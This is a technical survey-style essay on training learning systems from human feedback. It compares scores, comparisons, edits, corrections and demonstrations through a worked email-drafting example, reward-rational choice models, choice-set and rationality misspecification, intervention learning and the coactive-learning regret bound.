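# Corrections, Edits and Demonstrations as Feedback for Learning Systems

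## Scoring an output and showing a better one

People teach machine-learning systems in two broad ways. They can judge what a system did, with a mark out of ten, a thumbs-up or a choice between two attempts, or they can show it something better. For example, a worker pushes a robot arm onto a safer path, an editor rewrites a paragraph that a language model drafted, or a driver drives the route while the system records it. Judging dominates the training of language models. In the usual recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose between pairs of the model's own answers, and engineers train the model to give answers more like the chosen ones. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that pairwise choice is so common that many researchers treat RLHF as a synonym for learning from preferences.

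Annotators want to be paid for comparing answers, but users of a writing assistant correct its drafts anyway because they need the text, and the software can record those corrections as examples of better outputs.

### An assistant that drafts an email

Lena manages a survey project. She types a request into a writing assistant: tell Ms Okafor that the report will come on Tuesday, not Friday. The assistant drafts this:

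> Dear Ms Okafor, I hope this email finds you well. Due to unforeseen circumstances, the report will be delayed by a few days. We apologise for any inconvenience this may cause. Kind regards, Lena

The assistant's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn a situation into a text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) denotes the policy by π, which assigns each context *x* a probability distribution over texts *y*. A draft is one sample from that distribution. The context consists of Lena's request and anything else the software gives the assistant, such as the open document or her calendar.

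Lena is the *teacher* here, meaning whoever gives the feedback: a user, a paid annotator, a designer, or a program standing in for one of them. The *intended policy* is the behaviour that the teacher or designer wants, in this email and all the others, even if they could not write it down, as is often the case. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that users may be unaware of some of their preferences, may leave others out of the prompt, and may want different things for different recipients. In their experiments, GPT-4 takes the place of human users and edits emails according to a hidden list of preferences, which call for short, informal emails to a friend and structured, respectful ones to a superior.

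How good a text is by the teacher's lights is its *utility*, written U(*x*, *y*). Suppose that Lena's draft is worth 4 to her and the best possible email 10. She never types these numbers in, and the learner never sees them. They serve to define what the learner is trying to reduce, its *regret*: the utility that the teacher loses by getting the system's outputs in place of the best ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, average it over T rounds:

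$$\mathrm{REG}_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr)$$

where $y_t^*$ is the best output in round *t* and $y_t$ the one that the system presented. If the best email is worth 10 each time and three successive drafts are worth 4, 6 and 8, the average regret is (6 + 4 + 2)/3 = 4. Since the utility is hidden, researchers either compute regret in simulations, where they wrote the utility themselves, or prove mathematical limits on it.

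### Five kinds of feedback on one draft

Lena could respond to the draft in several ways.

| Feedback | What the learner receives | Who wrote the alternative | What Lena must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: "4 out of 10" | A number for this draft | Nobody | Rate drafts on a steady scale |
| Comparison: she prefers this draft to a second, chattier one | An ordering of two drafts | The assistant | Read both and recognise the better |
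| Partial edit: she cuts the opening pleasantry and changes "by a few days" to "until Tuesday" | The draft and a better text | Lena, working from the draft | Find a fault and repair it |
| Full rewrite | The draft and a new text | Lena, after reading the draft | Compose the email |
| Email written from scratch | The request and a text, with no draft | Lena | Do the whole task unaided |

A score of 4 doesn't show whether the draft lost points for the missing date, the stock phrases or the stiff tone. To find out, the assistant has to try other drafts and collect more scores. People may also use the scale inconsistently. Shivaswamy and Joachims designed their method partly for users who have difficulty rating outputs consistently. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how its performance compared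 with their expectations. A draft that earns a 4 today might therefore earn a 6 after a week of worse ones.

Comparisons don't require a scale. They are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The drawback is that the assistant writes both candidates. If neither draft mentions Tuesday, Lena can't show that she wants the date included by choosing between them.

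With an edit, the alternative comes from the teacher. An edit is one form of *correction*, an improved action that the teacher makes by changing what the system is doing or has just done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a correction as a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. The result doesn't have to be good. Lena had a meeting to get to, and her partial edit leaves "Due to unforeseen circumstances" and the boilerplate apology in place. It may raise the email from 4 to 6. If she had sent the draft unchanged, the log would contain an *empty edit*, in which the second text equals the first. Metz, Lindner and colleagues note that a system can interpret this non-engagement as silent agreement. It could just as well mean that she did not read the draft closely.

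For her full rewrite, Lena replaces everything:

> Hi Ada, the report will reach you on Tuesday, not Friday, because the survey data came in late. Three chapters are done and I can send them today. Lena

This might score 9. It has the same form in the log as the partial edit (context, draft, new text), so a program cannot determine from the form alone how close Lena came to the best email.

An email that she writes without any draft is a *demonstration*, in which the teacher performs the whole task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues define it as behaviour drawn from an expert's policy and not tied to any particular attempt by the system. They generally assume that it is optimal, which is a strong assumption for an email typed on a phone. People cannot perform some other tasks at all. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a paper on an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, mentions continuous control,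 where a human may be unable to produce the motion that the machine should learn.

### From feedback to a changed policy

For a demonstration, the obvious procedure is imitation. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example outputs, by choosing the policy that makes those examples most probable. With *n* examples, each pairing a context $x_i$ with a text $y_i'$, SFT maximises

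$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_i'\mid x_i).$$

The formula includes neither the draft nor any judgment of quality, so every example is a target, whether it deserved a score of 6 or 10.

Comparisons need a model of how people choose. Most researchers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in utility:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(U(x,y_1)-U(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

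Two outputs with equal utility are each preferred with probability one half. If Lena's partly edited email is worth 6 and the draft 4, she prefers the edited email with probability σ(2), about 0.88. If the rewrite is worth 9, she prefers it to the draft with probability σ(5), above 0.99. A single recorded choice looks the same in both cases. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes the related criticism that the model gives the probability that one output is preferred to another, but not by how much.

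The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding 100 to the utility of every possible reply to Lena's request does not change any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore cannot establish whether two drafts are both excellent or both useless. However, Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity does not affect which policy is best under the RLHF objective.

That objective normally calls for two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, a stand-in for U, to the comparisons. They then train the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that solves the second stage has a known form, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where *r* is the reward. Solving for *r* gives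 β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the context alone. Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from another, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves only the policy. This is *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

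Here $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the average is over all recorded pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the objective as the foundation for modern preference-alignment methods. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), its match with RLHF depends on an implicit assumption.

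Metz, Geiszl and colleagues fit a reward model to predict each score, minimising the squared error, and then train the policy by reinforcement learning on the predictions.

### Why a partial edit is awkward to classify

The taxonomy of Metz and colleagues separates two properties of feedback that are easy to confuse. Feedback can evaluate or instruct, and it can be absolute or relative. A score evaluates one output on its own, and a comparison evaluates one against another. A demonstration instructs without reference to anything the system did, while a correction instructs relative to a particular attempt. Lena's partial edit is thus a concrete text, like a demonstration, but as in a comparison, she claims only that it is better than the system's attempt.

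Both standard ways of training on the edit distort it. SFT on the partly edited email makes the assistant more likely to write "Due to unforeseen circumstances", a phrase that Lena dislikes but had no time to remove. Misra and colleagues give this as the reason for using preferences, since a user may only partly improve a draft and leave it far from the best response. If DPO is run on the pair, with the edited text preferred and the draft rejected, the shared phrases largely cancel. But the loss uses only the order of the two texts, so it treats two poor emails in the right order the same as a poor one and a good one. It ignores the evidence that Lena sent the edited version to a client and presumably found it acceptable. Also, the model generates both answers in the standard DPO procedure, whereas here the user writes one of them by editing the other. Misra and colleagues warn that this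 difference affects both the theory and the results.

In practice, the classification depends heavily on the modeller. Metz and colleagues trained reward models on corrections and demonstrations with the same Bradley–Terry loss, which compares a preferred behaviour with a rejected one. For corrections, the rejected behaviour was the system's original attempt. Demonstrations don't come with a rejected behaviour, so they used random behaviour instead. Programs generated all the feedback, with well-trained agents acting as the teacher. Jeon and colleagues offer a more general account, in which all feedback is a choice from a set of alternatives. An improved trajectory can count as a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories.

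### Efficiency and exposure

How much more efficiently does an improved action convey the target than a score does? And how much more does it reveal about its author, the policy the author had in mind, and the purpose behind that policy?

Counting the possible messages is a rough first way to compare the efficiency of different kinds of feedback. A comparison without ties has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. A ten-point score carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A free edit can carry far more, because it selects one text from a practically unlimited number. But the size of a message doesn't measure how much it conveys about the target. Lena wrote "reach you" where "arrive" would have done, and a learner would learn nothing useful from that choice. Her time also matters, since a demonstration generally takes more concentration than a click. A comparison of efficiency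 therefore has to state whether it measures progress per item of feedback or per minute of the teacher's work.

Exposure needs finer distinctions, because an edit can reveal three different things.

The *wanted action* is the output itself, which in this email is the words "until Tuesday". The *purpose* is the reason for wanting it. Lena may want exact dates in all client emails, or she may know that Ms Okafor has a board meeting on Monday and must plan around the delay. Both purposes produce the same edit but call for different behaviour next time. The third thing is the *person*. Lena's rewrite shows that she is on first-name terms with the client, dislikes formal closings, and knew about the late survey data, which she hadn't mentioned in her request.

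Evidence from real users suggests that this third kind of content is common. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed American clinicians' edits to notes from 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties. The notes were drafted by a commercial medical scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support, perhaps because the clinician had seen a laboratory result or spoken to a colleague. Such a change may be correct, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to assert things without evidence. They also distinguish "personal" edits, such as those reflecting a liking for bullet points or certain abbreviations, from edits that reflect what clinicians in general want.

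The purpose of a revision is harder to determine, even with data this rich. Jeong and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to split each revision into units that each serve a single clinician intent and to describe those intents. The descriptions are therefore the model's interpretation of why the clinicians made their changes.

The person who edits an output also may not be the person whose intentions the system is supposed to follow. Jeon and colleagues observe that designers and end users may have different objectives, and that adapting a system to its users takes some control away from its designers. If Lena's employer wants a legal disclaimer under every client email and she deletes it each time, her edits clearly record her own intended policy but misrepresent her employer's.

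## How a correction is read as a choice among alternatives

When Lena changes "by a few days" to "until Tuesday", what a learner can infer depends on what else she might have written. If her only alternative was to leave the draft alone, the edit shows that the new wording is better than the old. If she considered every phrasing she could think of, it also shows that she preferred this one to all the others, such as a fuller apology or a reason for the delay.

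This dependence is central to *reward-rational choice*, the framework in which Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as choosing, even acts that people wouldn't usually call choices. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, and a learner can take that into account.

### Options, grounding and rationality

To apply the framework, a modeller starts with the *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$, the options that the teacher could have picked. Options are not always behaviours. A thumbs-up isn't a path through a room, and neither is a shove on a robot's elbow. A *grounding function* ψ therefore maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, usually a trajectory ξ, which is the sequence of positions and actions that a robot goes through. The reward *r* then gives each trajectory a number, as Lena's utility did for emails. The last assumption is that the teacher picks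 better options more often, though not always:

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\bigr)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\bigl(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\bigr)}$$

This is *Boltzmann rationality*, and β is the rationality coefficient. A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model by imagining a person who settles for a good enough option, with a reward that averages ε below the best available. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

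The learner updates its beliefs about the reward by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r\mid c^*)\propto P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})\,P(r)$$

Rejected options matter because they appear in the denominator of the choice formula. If a candidate reward function gives a high value to an option the teacher rejected, it makes her actual choice look unlikely, so the function loses probability. As β grows without limit, the update becomes a hard constraint, $r(\psi(c^*))\ge r(\psi(c))$ for every option *c*, and the learner discards any reward function that violates it. Summing over every email Lena could have written is impossible in practice, so researchers approximate the sum or look only for the most likely reward function.

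Each kind of feedback has its own options and grounding:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories that the robot presents | The trajectory itself |
| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and the teacher's better one | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every change that the teacher could have made to the robot's position at that moment | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
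| Demonstration | Every trajectory that the teacher could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | For +1, the robot's trajectory; for −1, the trajectory that the teacher expected |

Under this account, a score compares the learner's trajectory with the one the teacher expected, but the learner never observes the expected one. With an edit, the learner sees both the original text and the corrected version.

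A modeller can treat a push on a robot arm as an improvement, which implies only that the new trajectory is better than the old one, or as a correction, which also implies that no other push would have been better. The second reading assumes much more about the teacher. The improvement model compares only two options, one of which did not exist until the teacher made it, so it ignores why she made this change and not another. This wastes information, but the modeller does not have to guess what she considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit choice set is risky because nobody observes it, so the modeller may get it wrong.

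### The robot and the rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a grid of cells from a start to a goal, with a rug in the way. The reward has three weights, for going on the rug, for getting the rug dirty, and for reaching the goal, so each possible reward function is a point in a three-dimensional space. Under the hard-constraint version, each piece of feedback rules out part of that space.

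In a comparison, the robot shows one path across the rug and one around it, and the person chooses the path around. This choice rules out the half of the space in which going on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there.

A demonstration of a path around the rug rules out more reward functions, because the person could have taken any path. Some of those paths never reach the goal, so the learner can discard reward functions in which reaching the goal is bad. Others touch the rug, so the learner can also discard those in which dirtying the rug is good.

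A correction falls between a demonstration and a comparison. The person nudges the robot's path off the rug, and the alternatives are all the other possible nudges. The learner finds out about the rug and the dirt, as it does from the demonstration, but again gets no information about the goal, because the grounding holds the ends of the path in place as it bends, so every possible correction reaches the goal. If the modeller treats the same nudge as an improvement, there are only two paths to compare, and the learner gets a single constraint, as it does from a comparison.

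### One edit with two choice sets

A small example lets us calculate the effect. Lena's draft, A, says the report will be late "by a few days". She changes it to B, "until Tuesday". She could also have written C, "until Tuesday, because the survey data came in late". Suppose the learner has two hypotheses about her, gives each a probability of 0.50, and assumes β = 1. Under hypothesis 1, she wants the date but dislikes giving reasons to clients. Under hypothesis 2, she would like C even more than B.

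| | Reward of A, B, C | Probability of B, choosing from A and B | Probability of B, choosing from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0.787 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 0.881 | 0.259 |

If the choice was between A and B, both hypotheses predict the edit equally well, so the learner still gives each a probability of 0.50. If C was available too, Lena would usually have picked it under hypothesis 2, so the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.787/(0.787 + 0.259), or about 0.75, whereas the hard constraint would rule out hypothesis 2.

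However, Lena was in a hurry. If she never thought of C, she was choosing only between A and B, and her edit provides no evidence about whether she likes reasons. The increase from 0.50 to 0.75 is then an error, which the learner cannot detect from the edit.

### Options that the teacher never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error. In their introductory example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

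They classify errors by how the assumed set overlaps with the real one and by whether the best option was actually available to the person. Lena's case shows why the second point matters. If hypothesis 1 is true, B is the best option and she considered it. Wrongly adding C to the assumed set then happens to make the learner more confident of the truth. If hypothesis 2 is true, she never considered the best option, and the same mistake leads the learner away from the truth.

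Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in four small grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. They compared a robot that used the right choice set with one that used a wrong set, and recorded the reward lost. The median loss was zero for every class of error, since the robot often ended up with the same behaviour, but the average loss varied widely. It was 0.228 when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one that the person lacked. It was 2.059 when the robot's set included a better option but left out some of the person's real ones.

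In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. This happens when she picks the best of several bad options and the robot is wrong about which options she had. Suppose she can demonstrate only two long routes through lava, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes that she could have taken shorter and safer routes, and doesn't know about the worse route she rejected, her choice looks like the worst one available. The robot then infers that she wants long routes and lava.

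A correction offers some protection against this because, unlike a demonstration, it shows the learner at least one option that the teacher rejected, namely the system's own output. As long as that output is in the assumed set and is worse than the correction, the correction cannot look like the worst choice.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, which makes the worst case less likely. That advice fits their results, but large sets can still cause losses. In one experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered and rejected routes that didn't. This mismatch alone led to a loss of 0.666. Their choice sets were mostly random, and they acknowledge that real people's sets would not be.

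### Overrating the teacher

The value of β is also a guess. Many researchers set it to 1 or leave it out, which has the same effect. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

Lena's choice of draft B over A and C raises the probability of hypothesis 1 to only 0.63 with β = 0.5, but to 0.95 with β = 3. If she considered C and skipped it in haste, though she would have liked it better, the higher β makes the learner almost certain of a false hypothesis. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a teacher picks a worse option, the likelihood of her true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If she always picks the best option, her true reward remains among the most likely explanations at any β, so assuming a low β makes the learner less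 confident but doesn't mislead it.

They recommend estimating β from data. The experimenter tells people which reward to aim for, observes how well they do, and fits β to the result. They tested this with seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, fitting β also helped with people who were short-sighted, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen, because no single noise level can reproduce every systematic mistake.

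The teacher's assumed rationality affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when the teacher was highly rational, and comparisons were better when she was not. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of mostly uninformative options, whereas a learner can design a comparison so that either answer is informative.

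*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case where a wrong β and a wrong choice set are hard to tell apart. A simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward and never sees a bigger one further away. A learner that assumes β = 10 infers that she values the two rewards about equally. Across the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed the learner's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.

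### When the teacher does nothing

Making no correction is also a choice, and its meaning also depends on the options. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between two options, "off" and doing nothing. Doing nothing then shows only that the person preferred the robot's trajectory to having it stop where it was. If the options include every possible correction, doing nothing is far stronger evidence, because it shows that the person preferred the robot's trajectory to every other trajectory she could have produced by correcting it.

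In the example with three drafts, suppose that Lena sends A unchanged. The two hypotheses value A equally, as they do B, so again only the fact that she did not write C separates them. If she read the draft, hypothesis 1 rises to 0.75, as before. If she reads only half of her drafts and sends the others unread, it rises to just 0.52, and even if she reads nine out of ten, it reaches only 0.60. A real edit keeps its full weight, because she couldn't have changed the sentence without reading it. Empty edits are therefore weaker evidence than real edits, and a learner that ignores inattention will overrate them.

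Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume less about silence. They consider a person who supervises a self-driving car and takes the wheel when needed. They assume that the car's actions are "good enough" as long as she doesn't take over, even if she would have driven differently. Their learner estimates a cost for each action in each situation. Training pushes the cost below a threshold for actions she let pass, and above it for the last few actions before she took over. While she is driving, her own action must have a lower cost than any alternative.

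Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale model car with one human expert, and compared it with a method that learns only from the expert's driving during takeovers. Their method took longer to learn to avoid collisions, needing 311 samples of expert driving to get round a corner safely, while the other needed 223. But the other method's final policy was 60% jerkier. Its training data came mostly from emergency recoveries, whereas theirs also included the smooth stretches in which the expert did nothing.

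In their simulations, the expert was a program whose tolerance they could adjust. When it almost never intervened, the car failed to learn. They point out that supervising still requires alertness, and that their method works when the expert is consistent. They also cite an earlier method that estimates whether a teacher leans towards praise or criticism. It treats silence as a sign of poor work if the teacher usually praises good work, and as a sign of good work if the teacher only criticizes.

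People may also stay silent because stepping in is too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this in their model. A person intervenes with probability

$$\Phi\bigl(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')]-c\bigr)$$

where *Q* is the value of an action in situation *s*, *a* is what the person would do, *a′* is what they expect the robot to do, *c* is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If stepping in would gain 2 and the effort costs 1, the person intervenes 84% of the time. If the effort costs 3, this drops to 16%, although the robot's mistake is just as bad. The model also makes silence depend on what people *expect* of the robot, since they have to decide before they see its next move.

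In most of their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık generated the interventions from the same model that the learner assumed, which favours their method. Their study with ten people is a better test. In it, the model was better than a standard classifier at predicting when participants would take over a real robot arm. However, the model uses only information about the current situation, and Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may wait and see before they act.

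Newer evidence suggests that people do wait before stepping in. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. This contradicts a common way of simulating teachers, used for instance in *RLIF* (2023), where the expert may step in whenever the robot's current action is worse than the expert's by some margin. It also weakens the case for counting every uncorrected step as approved, since people let single bad actions pass.

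The participants' task was to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the protocol may have encouraged this pattern. A model based on progress predicted takeovers better than the alternatives, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. It is still hard to model when people will intervene, and therefore what it means when they don't.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked whether the corrections were improvements, using a value function from a well-trained robot to score the actions. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Some of the remaining cases may reflect a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side, which the value function undervalues. If the scores are accurate, though, even the cautious assumption behind "improvement", that the new action is better than the old one,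 failed in at least three out of ten corrections.

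## Coactive learning from slight improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced *coactive learning*, a model in which Lena only has to return something somewhat better than what the system presented, and can get it wrong now and then. They prove that a very simple algorithm still gets closer and closer to the best outputs, although it never receives a score or a perfect example.

### One round and one update

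In each round, the system receives a context $x_t$, such as Lena's request, and presents an output $y_t$. The user returns an output $\bar y_t$, which may be an edited text, a reordered list of search results, or a film she rented instead of the one recommended. The system then updates its policy before the next request.

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) explain in *Coactive Learning*, the longer journal version of their paper, that neither the user nor the system could find the best output alone. Only the user knows what she likes, but she can't search through every possible output as the system can. She picks roughly the best of the options she considers. As in the improvement model, the learner uses only the output it presented and the one she returned.

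The utility is a weighted sum of features, $U(x,y)=w_*\cdot\varphi(x,y)$. The function φ turns a context and an output into a list of numbers, and $w_*$ contains the weight that the user gives to each. The system knows φ but not $w_*$, so it keeps its own estimate *w*, which starts at zero. The algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, repeats three operations:

1. Present the output $y_t$ with the highest score $w_t\cdot\varphi(x_t,y)$.
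2. Receive the user's output $\bar y_t$.
3. Set $w_{t+1}=w_t+\varphi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\varphi(x_t,y_t)$.

Suppose the assistant describes emails by three features: whether they give an exact date, how many stock phrases they contain, and whether they give a reason. Lena's true weights are (1, −1, 1). Her partial edit then raises the utility by 2, matching the rise from 4 to 6 assumed earlier.

| | Exact date | Stock phrases | Reason |
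|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial edit | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Difference, which the learner adds to *w* | 1 | −1 | 0 |

After this round, *w* is (1, −1, 0). With these weights, the draft scores −3, Lena's edit scores −1, and an email with an exact date and no stock phrases scores 1. The assistant will therefore write that last kind of email next time, which is better than anything Lena has shown it. SFT on the same edit would have taught it to keep two stock phrases.

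The assistant's weight on reasons is still 0, so suppose that it leaves a reason out of the next email and Lena adds one. The difference is (0, 0, 1), and *w* becomes (1, −1, 1), which matches her true weights. Real edits rarely change only the features the user cares about, and the update adjusts the weight of every feature that changed. If the assistant also measured length and Lena's edit happened to shorten the email, it would begin to favour short emails. It would unlearn this only after later edits that made emails longer.

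### How much better the edit has to be

To prove results about the algorithm, Shivaswamy and Joachims need to measure how helpful the user is. Feedback is *strictly α-informative* if it always closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between the system's output and the best one. Lena's draft was worth 4 and the best email 10, so the gap was 6. Her partial edit closed a third of it (α = 1/3), and her full rewrite, worth 9, closed five sixths.

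No real user is this reliable, so they add a *slack* term $\xi_t$ for rounds in which the user falls short:

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\bigl(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr)-\xi_t$$

With α = 1/3, an edit of the same draft should gain 2. If Lena accidentally lowers the email's value from 4 to 3, the slack is 3. If she sends the draft unchanged, the slack is 2. The algorithm does nothing after an empty edit because the difference is zero, so it doesn't treat inattention as approval. But each poor draft she sends unchanged weakens the guarantee.

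In the 2015 version, the inequality becomes an equation and slack can be negative. Lena's rewrite gained 5 when 2 would have been enough, so its slack is −3, which cancels out the slack from the edit that made the email worse. A weaker condition requires the user to close enough of the gap only on average, over everything she might have returned.

The algorithm doesn't use α or the slack, which appear only in the analysis, so the assistant can start learning from Lena without an estimate of how helpful she is. This is an advantage over the Boltzmann models, which need an estimate of her rationality.

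### The regret bound and its proof

If no feature vector is longer than *R*, then for any α between 0 and 1 the average regret of the preference perceptron satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}_T\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

The proof has three steps. Write $\Delta_t$ for the difference that the learner adds to its weights in round *t*.

The weights can't grow quickly. Expanding the square of the updated vector gives

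$$\lVert w_{T+1}\rVert^2=\lVert w_T\rVert^2+2\,w_T\cdot\Delta_T+\lVert\Delta_T\rVert^2$$

The middle term is never positive, because the system presented the output that scored highest under $w_T$, and the user's output can't score higher. The last term is at most $4R^2$, because it is the squared length of the difference between two vectors of length at most *R*. Each round therefore adds at most $4R^2$ to the squared length, and after *T* rounds the length is at most $2R\sqrt T$.

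However, every improvement pushes the weights towards the user's. The learner's weights are the sum of the differences $\Delta_t$, so $w_{T+1}\cdot w_*$ equals the sum of $\Delta_t\cdot w_*$, which is the total utility the user has added with her edits.

The last step combines the two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr)\;\le\;2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt T$$

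The total improvement grows at most as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average improvement per round must shrink. Under the α-informative condition, each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack, so the average regret must also shrink, apart from the slack. Substituting this condition and dividing by α*T* gives the bound.

If *R* and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ are both 1, so that a single output can lose at most 2, and there is no slack, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 400/α² rounds. This is 400 rounds if the user always returns the best output, 1,600 if she closes half of the gap, and 40,000 if she closes a tenth of it. A smaller α also increases the effect of the user's errors, because the bound divides the slack by α too. With an average slack of 0.02, the first term is 0.02 at α = 1 but 0.2 at α = 0.1, and further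 rounds do not reduce it.

Many companies would rather retrain a system periodically than after each edit. If the learner updates only once every *k* rounds, the second term of the bound grows by a factor of √*k*. With *k* = 100 and perfect feedback, reaching the guarantee of 0.1 takes 40,000 rounds instead of 400.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can do better in general. In their example, a user makes *T* yes-or-no requests, each about a feature that no other request involves. Whatever the system answers, the user wanted the opposite, and each feature has a weight of $1/\sqrt T$ in absolute value. She corrects every answer perfectly, but the corrections don't help with later requests. The system loses $2/\sqrt T$ in utility every round, so its average regret is exactly the upper bound for $R=\lVert w_*\rVert=\alpha=1$. The example needs as many features as rounds, though,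 and most users don't present a system with something entirely new every time. Recent work uses this limitation to prove better guarantees.

### Why the learner doesn't have to explore

Researchers who study online learning usually assume one of two kinds of feedback. In a *bandit* problem, the learner tries an option and finds out only how good that option was, as when Lena scores a draft. With *full information*, it finds out how good every option would have been. Coactive learning lies between them because the learner gets information about two options, the one it presented and the one the user returned, but finds out only which is better. The most similar problem is the *dueling bandit*, where the learner also finds out which of two options is better but has to choose both itself.

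A bandit learner has to explore. It can only learn whether an unusual kind of email is good by sending Lena one, so it sometimes presents drafts that it predicts will be worse. The preference perceptron always presents the draft it currently scores highest, and if Lena would like something it has never tried, she can add it herself. The algorithm also doesn't need the best direction in which to change its weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims trace their analysis to a 1973 result that a learner can make progress with any direction that on average points partly the right way. Lena's improvement to a draft provides such a direction.

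The user still has to search for improvements, because the α-informative condition requires them to find something better whenever it exists, and the slack increases when they don't. If Lena never thinks of offering the finished chapters early, the assistant may never learn that she would like the idea.

### Clicks as improvements

Few people would reorder search results just to give a search engine feedback, so Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether ordinary clicks could supply the improved output. They used recordings from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates answered ten questions with Google, averaging 2.2 searches and 1.8 clicks per question. For each question, they took the ranking from the student's first search and put every result the student had clicked at the top, including results from later searches. They scored the quality of each ranking using relevance judgments from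 five other people.

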